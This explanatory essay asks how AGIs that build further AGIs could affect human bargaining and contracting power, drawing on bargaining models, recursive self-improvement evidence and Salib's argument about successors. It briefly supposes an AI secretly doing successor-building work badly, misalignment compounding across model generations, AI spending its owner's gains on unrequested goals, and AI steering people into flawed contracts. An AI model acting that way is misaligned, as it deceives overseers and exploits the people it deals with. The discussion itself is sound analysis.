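# AGIs that build further AGIs: what would happen to human bargaining and contracting power

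## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. That work includes negotiating prices, drafting contracts and doing AI research, so an AGI could presumably do business with people and also help to build better AGIs, or build them alone. If so, people would have to do business with parties that are better at making deals than they are and that keep improving without human help. The question is what would then happen to human bargaining power and contracting power. Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of what a deal is worth. Contracting power is the legal capacity and practical ability to make binding agreements, shape their terms and get them enforced.

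The question in this form goes back to John Linarelli, a professor of commercial law at Durham University. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (2019), he asked "what if AGIs could someday produce other AGIs on their own", and added that these might surpass humans in transactions. Just before that, he had asked whether programmers should build a "disability" into an AGI so that it could not out-negotiate a human. He called these hard questions about whether AGI would threaten humanity, placed them outside the article's scope, and went on to discuss how a legal system might come to recognise an AGI.

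### The article around the question

Linarelli asked what happens when an AGI is itself a party to a contract, and so can owe money or sue for it. The automated contracting that existed in 2019 was far from this. One of his examples is Fizzy, a flight-delay insurance product from AXA. If the plane was more than two hours late, code offered the passenger compensation without anyone filling in a form, but the parties to the contract were still a passenger and a company. An AI that negotiates for a firm is likewise only a go-between.

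He answered that contract law could cope, because courts judge agreement by outward words and conduct. This depended on the AGI's designers giving it a human-like grasp of exchange. It would need to understand ownership, compare what it gives up with what it gets, care about its reputation over repeated deals, and notice cheating.

That proviso makes the question he set aside more important than its place in the article suggests. Linarelli's safeguard is a design requirement, so it depends on whoever designs the AGI. That designer could be another AGI, and the article gives no reason why an AGI would pass on human-like dispositions about exchange to the systems it builds, let alone a handicap. Earlier in the article, while rebutting the objection that a human-made thing cannot have legal status, Linarelli himself wrote that AGIs "will probably be able to create other AGIs in the future".

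The question is a single sentence, and its wording comes from Linarelli's manuscript of 25 February 2019. Durham's repository holds this version, which the journal had accepted but not yet copy-edited. The *Uniform Law Review* published the article that June, and the repository lists it as *Artificial general intelligence and contract*. Nancy Kim quoted several passages from the printed version in a 2021 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, and those passages differ slightly in wording from the manuscript. Kim was interested in how little contract law requires of a contracting party's mind, and did not discuss the sentence about AGIs producing AGIs.

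Since then, nobody seems to have worked through both how AGIs might build further AGIs and what that would do to human bargaining and contracting power. Linarelli returned to AI and contract in two book chapters. *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation* (2025) lists six requirements an AI would have to meet before it could take part in forming a contract, such as acting on its own intentions and accepting a contract as a binding commitment. In *Contract law and advances in artificial intelligence* (2025), Linarelli judged that AI "is not there yet" and expected profound consequences for contract law once it is. Both abstracts concern the kind of mind a contracting party needs, and neither mentions AIs that build AIs.

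Existing work addresses the two halves of the question separately. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, asked whether an AGI can create a more intelligent AGI and, for one theoretical type of intelligence under idealised assumptions, answered "Not without outside help". The paper does not discuss bargaining. The closest work on bargaining is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which considers AGIs that make contracts and keep what they earn. Salib and Goldstein note that such AGIs could spend the money on data, computing power and AI research, and so raise their own intelligence. This is close to Linarelli's question, but they focus on whether humans and AGIs would fight, and they consider the terms of the deals mainly as a reason for peace.

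### Copies, successors, principals and agents

Linarelli's phrase "other AGIs" does not distinguish copies from successors, which have quite different consequences. A copy is another running instance of the same AI system, with the same abilities. A successor is a new system that an existing AI designs or trains and that is more capable than its maker. A company that runs a thousand copies of its negotiator can hold a thousand negotiations at once, but it has no more skill in each one than before. Making a copy requires a computer to run it on, while making a successor requires research that can fail.

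The meaning of AGI is less settled. *AGI*, a note by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Negotiation is economically valuable work, so adopting that definition comes close to assuming that an AGI negotiates better than people do. The more modest definition, under which an AGI does most intellectual work at least as well as a capable human, leaves that question open.

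AI researchers use "agent" to mean a program that pursues goals with some independence, while lawyers use it to mean someone who negotiates on behalf of another party, the principal, whom the deal binds and benefits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American legal definition, under which both sides agree to the relationship and the agent submits to the principal's control. Software does not agree to anything. Linarelli's AGI is odd because it is an agent in the researchers' sense and a principal in the lawyers' sense. From here on, "principal" and "agent" have their legal meanings, except in the phrase "AI agent".

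### One deal, with numbers

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a machine, and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The difference, 40, is the surplus, which is the value that the deal creates and that the two must divide. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the gains always add up to 40. At 80 each side gains 20. At 95 the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5, and both are still better off than with no deal.

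Bargaining power is whatever moves the price within that range. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free online economics textbook, defines it as a party's advantage in getting a larger share of the "economic rents" that an interaction makes possible. In a case like this one, those rents are the same as the surplus.

Some of that advantage comes from skill. A buyer who works out that the seller would settle for 60 can open at 62 and hold firm. But much of it comes from the outside option, which is what a party gets if this deal fails. Suppose the seller would settle for 60 because a scrap dealer has offered that much. If another dealer now offers 75, the seller's reservation price rises to 75, the surplus in the original deal shrinks to 25, and no buyer, however skilled, can get the machine for 70.

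CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* gives a starker case, in which an employer called Bunker makes an offer to a worker who could leave town. When life elsewhere is worth 50 to the worker, Bunker offers a bargain worth 51 and keeps 169. When life elsewhere improves to 80, the worker gets 81 and Bunker keeps 139. The worker gets more because leaving has become a better option, with no improvement in negotiating skill. In both cases, the bargain is worth just one unit more to the worker than leaving.

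So the capability gap, meaning the difference between two parties in their ability to find, negotiate, draft and enforce deals, is only one influence on who gets what. The damage it can do by itself is also limited. If the human is the seller and the AGI takes everything it can, the price falls to a little over 60, and the human is still no worse off than with no deal. The human does worse than that only if the outside option deteriorates, or if the human misjudges what the deal is worth and signs something that a better-informed person would have refused.

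### Five claims in one question

Linarelli's sentence contains or leads to at least five separate claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **AI systems build successors without humans.** This is a matter of AI research and engineering, and also of whether anyone would let it happen.
2. **The successors deal better than humans.** An AI could be superb at mathematics and mediocre at reading a counterparty. Only tests of actual bargaining can settle this.
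3. **Better dealing yields better terms.** Bargaining theory bears on this, and so do experiments that pit stronger negotiators against weaker ones.
4. **The law enforces those terms.** Courts might refuse to treat an AGI as a party, or might strike down a bargain that is too lopsided.
5. **The effects add up to a lasting loss of human power.** This is a claim about whole economies over years, and no single negotiation can establish it.

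If one of these five claims fails, the others can still hold. Suppose AI systems never manage to build successors alone, and human engineers stay involved to the end. Those engineers could still produce AGIs that out-negotiate everybody, and the other four claims would largely stand. The speed would change, and so would the chance for someone to intervene between one generation and the next. On the other hand, if price depends mostly on outside options, AGIs could build ever more capable successors for decades while the terms of ordinary deals hardly changed.

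Concluding that bad bargains lead to a lasting loss of power is the largest step in the argument, and the easiest to take without noticing. If a human seller gets 65 for the machine when an evenly matched negotiation would have given 80, the seller loses 15. After a thousand such sales, the seller is much poorer but can still refuse the next offer, sue over the last one, or sell to somebody else. The seller loses power permanently only if the buyer's gains from one round weaken the seller's position in the next. For instance, the buyer might use those gains to buy up the rival dealers who used to offer 60, which would lower the seller's reservation price, the least the seller would accept.

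### Who owns the AGI?

Where do the seller's missing 15 go? It depends on whether the AGI belongs to someone.

An owned AGI works for a human or a company, and its owner keeps the gains. When it buys the machine for 65 instead of 80, one group of people loses 15 and another gains it. That may be unfair, and it may concentrate wealth severely if only a few firms have the best systems, but humans as a group lose nothing. A seller who can hire an equally good AGI may not even lose the 15. An independent AGI deals for itself and keeps the proceeds, so humans as a group lose the 15. The AGI can then spend that money on its own goals, including the computing power and research needed to build a successor.

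Under present law, every AI system is owned. Salib and Goldstein explain that, by default, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, so its counterparty can refuse to perform without penalty. The AI's owner may take whatever it earns, forbid it to deal, or delete it. Salib and Goldstein want to give AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. They argue that trade would give humans and AGIs a reason not to attack each other. Linarelli's original question concerns independent AGIs, so it depends on a change in the law that has not happened. Linarelli accepted that an AGI would need explicit recognition by statute or some other legal route, perhaps with insurance or escrow requirements.

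In practice, the line between AGIs that are property and AGIs that are principals is blurry. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts even though they lack the legal personhood and standing to do so themselves. One workaround he mentions is for an agent to hire a human to act for it, and he points to websites that already offer this service, such as Rent-A-Human. An AGI that did this would legally be property but would behave much like a principal.

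Owning an AGI can also give less control than it seems to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, 2025) compares the designer of an AI to a principal who cannot write a complete contract, because the designer never specifies everything the system should want, and the system acts on what the designer did specify. The owner of such an AGI has legal title to the 15 but may find that the AGI has spent it on something the owner never asked for.

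## Can AI systems build their own successors, and would they?

The argument that machines will build better machines dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

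Much of Good's argument is hard to dispute, since a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing AI. But an intelligence explosion requires the improvements to come faster and faster, and Good gave no reason why they should. The machine might need ten years to design a slightly better one, which might then need twenty years for the next small step. Good also left open whether the machine would choose to build a successor.

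### When does progress feed on itself?

Growth economists have a standard way to model the speed. Research effort pushes a technology forward, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more effort. In symbols:

*g* = *k* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. *g* is the growth rate of *A*, *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling *E* doubles *g*. If λ is lower, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves.

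As long as humans do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers are different, because they run on the software they are improving. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, or the same number at twice the speed, so *E* doubles too. Replacing *E* with *A* in the formula gives:

*g* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

So growth accelerates only if λ > β, that is, if the returns to effort outweigh the rising difficulty. If the two are equal, progress continues at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows, even though AI systems are doing all the work.

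Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months and λ is 0.75, so that doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 1.68. If β is 0.25, each doubling of *A* also makes research 1.19 times harder. Each doubling is therefore 1.41 times faster than the one before, so they take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is only 41 months, by which time the formula gives infinitely efficient software. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to stop the process first.

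If β is 1.25 and everything else stays the same, each doubling of *A* makes research 2.38 times harder. This more than cancels the extra effort, so successive doublings take 12, 17, 24, 34 and 48 months. In this case AI systems build their own successors without human help, but there is no explosion.

Nobody knows for certain which case is closer to the truth. The two exponents are hard to measure because AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which produced a given advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham for METR, discusses a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

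The most obvious limit is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, which in AI usually means training or running a model on chips that are then unavailable for other work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and chips matter about equally, so that effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effort by only 1.41, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ/2 > β. The fast case above still meets this condition, at 0.375 against 0.25, but the 41 months become about 12 years. If labour counted for 30% and chips for 70%, the same case would not meet the condition, at 0.225 against 0.25.

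A shortage of chips could limit how fast AI systems build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If experiments take half of all research time and nobody can shorten them, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the pace. Favaro and Clark think that chip factories or electricity grids, rather than intelligence, might turn out to be the constraint. But as software improves, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments.

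### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on headcount, AI use, computing power and test scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

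The main measure was an index of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This interval does not account for METR's choice of method. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on a speed-up of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

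It is even less certain how much of this AI caused. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. One such factor may be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while whether people or AI systems invented it.

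Outsiders have no way to check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

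METR did contradict Anthropic where it could. Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR saw the private version and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

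Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. A model's capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Computing power was not growing any faster, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two count equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes an even bigger boost, perhaps tenfold.

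Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate but only weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which again requires λ > β. A year at double speed cannot show whether this condition holds, because a one-off boost from new tools would look much the same at first. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but because of the redactions, outsiders must also take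 this finding on trust.

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Favaro and Clark think this was also somewhat too high.

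Kwa (2026) used the same eightfold figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the code was as good and concise as before. This was a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but "we find good ones about as often as before".

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. The finding appeared in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied the first Gemini 4 model.

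Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind DeepMind's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own.

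The two accounts may be compatible. Recursive self-improvement strictly means AI systems that build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, but Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. That kind of help can bring releases forward without making capability grow faster. A company may also need increasing help from AI just to stay on its old trend, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Neither account refutes METR's estimate, which concerns another company.

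### People with AI, or AI alone?

Linarelli asked about AGIs that produce other AGIs "on their own", but all the figures above describe people using AI to build AI faster. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life". Faisal reports that DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu stressed that humans would keep overseeing the process.

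Clark expects this to change. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes him as writing that, in the near future, each version of Claude could come from the version before it "without human involvement". Anthropic has since proposed a way for the public to follow the shift. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the work of building the next model AI, rather than people, is doing.

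People still contribute mostly judgement about what to work on. AI is already far ahead of them at pursuing a goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The exact multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, but the comparison with the human is fair because the task is the same.

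The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

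Favaro and Clark doubt that this gap will hold progress back for long. They argue that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, while brilliant new ideas come years apart. They add that even if AI never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. They accept that more computing power and data might not produce good judgement, in which case progress could stall until somebody finds a new approach. They think this unlikely, because no ability they can measure has levelled off so far.

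This argument supports faster progress better than it supports progress without people. A company whose researchers each direct a hundred AI agents still has someone who decides what the next model is for and can examine it before it helps build its successor. That person could insist on a handicap like the one Linarelli described. Without such a person, any fault in one generation passes straight to the next. Favaro and Clark worry that the occasional misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and harder to understand.

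### Would an AGI want a successor?

An AGI that could build a successor alone might still decline to. Peter Salib, who co-wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argues this in his essay *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Humans have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, because it could override or destroy them. An AGI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor with different goals, which would pursue them at its maker's expense and which its maker could not stop. The argument also applies to self-improvement, because if an upgrade changes a system's goals, the upgraded version is a rival from the standpoint of the old ones.

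The argument applies to an AGI that has lasting goals, understands the danger that a successor might not share them, and does not know how to prevent this. Suppose the AGI can achieve 60% of what it wants by itself. A successor with the same goals would achieve 90%, and one with different goals would achieve none of it. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of passing the goals on is better than two in three, so an AGI that thinks its chances are even should not build one.

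In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by contrast, Stephen Omohundro expected advanced AIs to improve themselves because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But Omohundro also expected them to protect their goals from change, and Salib argues that an AI may be unable to do both. Whether an AGI would build a successor depends on how confident it can be about the successor's goals.

An AGI might become quite confident that it could control a successor, because an AGI that is good enough at AI research to build one may also be good enough to work out how to control it. *When AI builds itself* describes a small test of this problem at Anthropic. Researchers asked a team of Claude agents how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is roughly the position of an AGI with a more capable successor. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor,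 and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

That result is striking, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An AGI would want much better evidence before staking everything on a successor. Favaro and Clark leave open what would happen. They write that models might find a way to keep their successors aligned, or might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they could not.

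Competition weakens Salib's conclusion more. Suppose a rival AGI is about to build a successor, and an AGI that holds back will achieve only 20% of what it wants instead of 60%. The gamble is then worth taking at any chance of success above 22%. AI companies are already in this position. Favaro and Clark think a slowdown would probably be good for the world, but they say that a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is ahead. AGIs could agree to stop, either among themselves or with humans, but they would have the same difficulty checking that everyone complied, because training runs, as Favaro and Clark point out, are far easier to hide than missile silos.

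The AGI may not get to choose whether to build a successor. Companies currently decide when to train the next model, and an AI with misgivings would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly. Many systems might have no misgivings. An AI that aims only to finish its current task has no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, so it would build one on request.

Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a single AGI that answers to nobody and has no close competitors, which is very different from how AI development works in 2026. Even that AGI could acquire more chips or run more copies of itself to grow more powerful without risking its goals.

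If an independent AGI chooses to build a successor, it presumably expects the successor to share its goals. An AGI that cares about fair dealing for its own sake would therefore try to pass that on. A negotiating handicap that human designers impose is a less reliable safeguard, because the AGI has no such reason to pass it on and would do better if its successor could bargain without it.

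## How does greater ability turn into better terms?

How much an AGI would gain by bargaining without a handicap depends on how ability affects a negotiation. Economists have two standard models of how two parties divide a surplus, and neither contains a term for intelligence. Ability therefore has to affect the outcome through something in the models, such as patience, or through something both leave out.

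### Two models of a single bargain

The weighted Nash solution extends a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. For the machine in the earlier example, with reservation prices of 60 and 100, the solution is the price *p* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to a power that represents that side's bargaining power:

(*p* − 60)^α × (100 − *p*)^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the seller's weight, between 0 and 1, and the price is *p* = 60 + 40α. With equal weights, α is 0.5 and the price is 80. If the seller's weight rises to 0.7, the price rises to 88, so the seller gains 28 and the buyer 12.

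The weight α is the fraction of the surplus that the seller gets, and the formula doesn't show what would raise it. α could stand for persuasiveness, stubbornness or a well-chosen opening offer. Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) mentions a more concrete interpretation, in which the weights reflect how often each side gets to make an offer. An AGI that replies within a second might then gain just by making seven of every ten offers, but a human would cancel that advantage by reading only the latest message each evening.

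α cannot exceed 1, whatever it stands for. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 earns the seller an extra 8, and all the later generations of better negotiators together can add only another 12. Outside options can matter just as much. The rival offer of 75 to the seller in the earlier example raises the price between evenly matched parties from 80 to 87.50, almost as large a gain as the 8 from the higher α.

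Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) does explain the split. Two parties take turns making offers, and delay costs both of them something. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a gain of 10 in the next round at 9 today. If δ1 (delta) is the discount factor of whoever moves first and δ2 is the other party's, the first mover's share of the surplus is:

(1 − δ2) ÷ (1 − δ1δ2)

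If both factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%. If the other party's factor is 0.8, the first mover gets 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71%. If the seller moves first, the machine's price is about 81 in the first case and 88.60 in the second.

The less patient buyer has no reason to refuse 88.60. Accepting it gains the buyer 11.40. The buyer could instead refuse, make a counteroffer in the next round and keep 14.30, but at a discount factor of 0.8 that is also worth 11.40 today.

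So what counts here is the ability to wait, which depends mostly on circumstances. Someone with rent due on Friday has a low discount factor, however clever they are. An AGI could often wait without losing much, since a negotiation takes up little of its time and it can pursue other deals meanwhile. Better reasoning gains it nothing in the model, because Rubinstein assumes that both sides reason perfectly and know each other's discount factors. A human who can't work out the right counteroffer will do worse than the formula predicts, but against a human who can, an AGI does no better than an equally patient person.

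Moving first matters less as the rounds get shorter. If rounds are short enough that both discount factors are 0.99, the first mover gets only 50.3% of the surplus. This may be relevant to AI negotiators, which can exchange offers very quickly. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites experiments in which they already bargain roughly as Rubinstein's theory predicts.

### Guessing the other side's limit

Both models assume each side knows the other's reservation price. In practice people hide theirs, and working out the hidden price is probably the most direct way to turn ability into money.

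Suppose the seller has a cost of 60 and makes one final offer, knowing only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 100 or 85. Asking for 85 always works and gains the seller 25. Asking for 100 works half the time, for an average gain of 20. So the seller asks for 85, and a buyer who would have paid 100 saves 15 because the seller doesn't know their limit. A seller who can tell the two kinds of buyer apart charges each their limit and gains 32.50 on average, while neither kind of buyer gains anything from the trade.

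Guessing the buyer's limit helps the seller only if the guesses are fairly accurate. When the seller suspects that the limit is 100, asking for 100 earns more on average than the safe offer only if such suspicions are right more than 62.5% of the time (25 ÷ 40). A seller who guesses right 60% of the time therefore earns no more than one who tosses a coin. At 80% the average gain is 28.50, but one deal in ten fails because the seller asks for 100 from a buyer who would pay only 85.

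Better guessing by the seller doesn't always hurt buyers. If the lower limit is 70 instead of 85, a seller who can't tell buyers apart does best to ask for 100, and never sells to the buyers with the lower limit. A seller who can tell them apart can charge each buyer their limit and sell to everyone. More deals happen and no buyer is worse off, but the seller keeps all the extra value.

An AGI could look for clues in a person's wording, reply speed and past purchases. The obvious defence is to reveal as little as possible, which is easier for someone who buys a machine once than for a firm that has dealt with the same AGI for years.

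### Foreseeing what the contract leaves out

A party can also gain by thinking of things the other side has missed. In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller can sign a standard contract that both know may not suit the buyer. Either can make an effort beforehand to find flaws in it. If neither finds the problem, the buyer discovers it after delivery and needs the seller's help to fix it. The seller can then charge extra, which economists call hold-up.

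Suppose the machine costs 60 to make and is worth 100 if the design is right, and buyer and seller have equal bargaining weight. There is a one in four chance that the standard design is wrong, which makes the machine worth 20 less until the seller fixes it at a cost of 4. The fix creates a surplus of 16, which they split equally, so the buyer pays 12 to cover the cost and half the surplus. Since both know this might happen, they agree on 77.50 for the standard machine, rather than the 80 they would agree on if the design were certain to be right. Each gains 19.50 on average. The uncertainty gives neither side an advantage because both know equally little about whether the design is right.

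A buyer who spots the problem in advance asks for the right design, pays 80 and gains 20. A buyer who misses it pays 77.50 and then 12 more, and gains 10.50. Spotting the problem is therefore worth 9.50 to the buyer. Of that, 4 is a real saving because nobody has to fix anything, and 5.50 comes out of the seller's profit.

Foresight doesn't help the seller here, because a seller who spots the problem keeps quiet about it and later makes the same 8 on the fix as a seller who had no idea. Tirole concludes that each party tends to look for bad news about its own position. On this account, foresight helps an AGI most when it protects the AGI from an oversight.

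That changes if the AGI writes the contract, a case outside Tirole's model. An AGI seller that could always steer the human towards a faulty design, while the human still thought the risk was one in four, would gain 25.50 on every sale instead of an average of 19.50. The buyer would still gain 10.50. But if the flaw made the machine worth 60 less instead of 20, the initial price would be 72.50 and the buyer would have to pay another 32 for the fix. The total of 104.50 is more than the machine is worth, so the buyer would have been better off with no deal.

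The price also depends on how careful the seller thinks the buyer is. If the seller believes that this buyer catches four problems out of five, the standard contract costs about 79.40 instead of 77.50, because a careful buyer who has found nothing wrong probably has nothing to worry about. The best position for a buyer, Tirole writes, is "to be bright and not to be perceived so". An AGI that everyone knows to be an AGI could not be in that position. The worst-off buyer would be someone who reads contracts unaided when sellers assume that all buyers have an AI to check them. That person would pay the careful buyer's price and still miss the problem.

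AI might also leave fewer gaps in contracts for a party to overlook. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry in which even tiny drafting costs make it worthwhile to leave a contract vague. If AI made drafting almost free, contracts could cover many more situations. Rinehart sees several obstacles, including the difficulty of proving a breach in court and American laws against practising law without a licence. More detailed contracts would help a human only if somebody capable had checked the details for them.

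### Terms that nobody can check

A contract for a water concession can run to several thousand pages. Few people could read it properly, but an AI could, so a human with a good AI can cope with the length. But there are also terms that no reader, human or AI, can check. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with multiplication. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from the product is much harder, and for a number with 1,000 digits no known method on an ordinary computer would finish in any reasonable time. If a contract's payout depended on a factor of such a number, only whoever had chosen the factors could know what the contract was worth.

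Nobody sells contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues found the same problem in products similar to the mortgage derivatives that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. In their model, a bank holds many classes of mortgages and knows that some are "lemons", which will certainly default. It packages the mortgages into derivatives, each of which pays a fixed amount unless too many of its mortgages default. If the bank mixes the mortgages at random, the lemons spread out and do little harm. But the bank can secretly concentrate them in a few derivatives, which the paper calls a booby trap.

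A small number of lemons can make a derivative much more likely to pay nothing. Suppose a bank builds a derivative from 100 mortgages, each with an even chance of default, and it pays nothing if more than 60 default. The chance of this is about 2%. If the bank replaces 20 of the mortgages with lemons that are certain to default, the chance rises to about 46%.

Buyers may be unable to detect that a seller has concentrated lemons in some derivatives, even if they can see exactly which mortgages each derivative contains. They don't know which classes of mortgages are lemons, so they have to look for any group of classes that appears together suspiciously often in some of the derivatives. If 20 classes out of 1,000 are lemons, there are more than 10^41 possible groups of 20.

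The result assumes that no clever algorithm can avoid checking every group. The problem can be drawn as a network with a dot for each derivative and each class of mortgages, and a line wherever a derivative contains a mortgage from that class. A booby trap is a patch with unusually many lines. The *densest subgraph assumption* holds that, for networks of certain proportions, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random network from one with such a patch hidden in it. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Nobody has proved the assumption, and Arora and colleagues chose nearly the strongest version consistent with the algorithms known in 2012.

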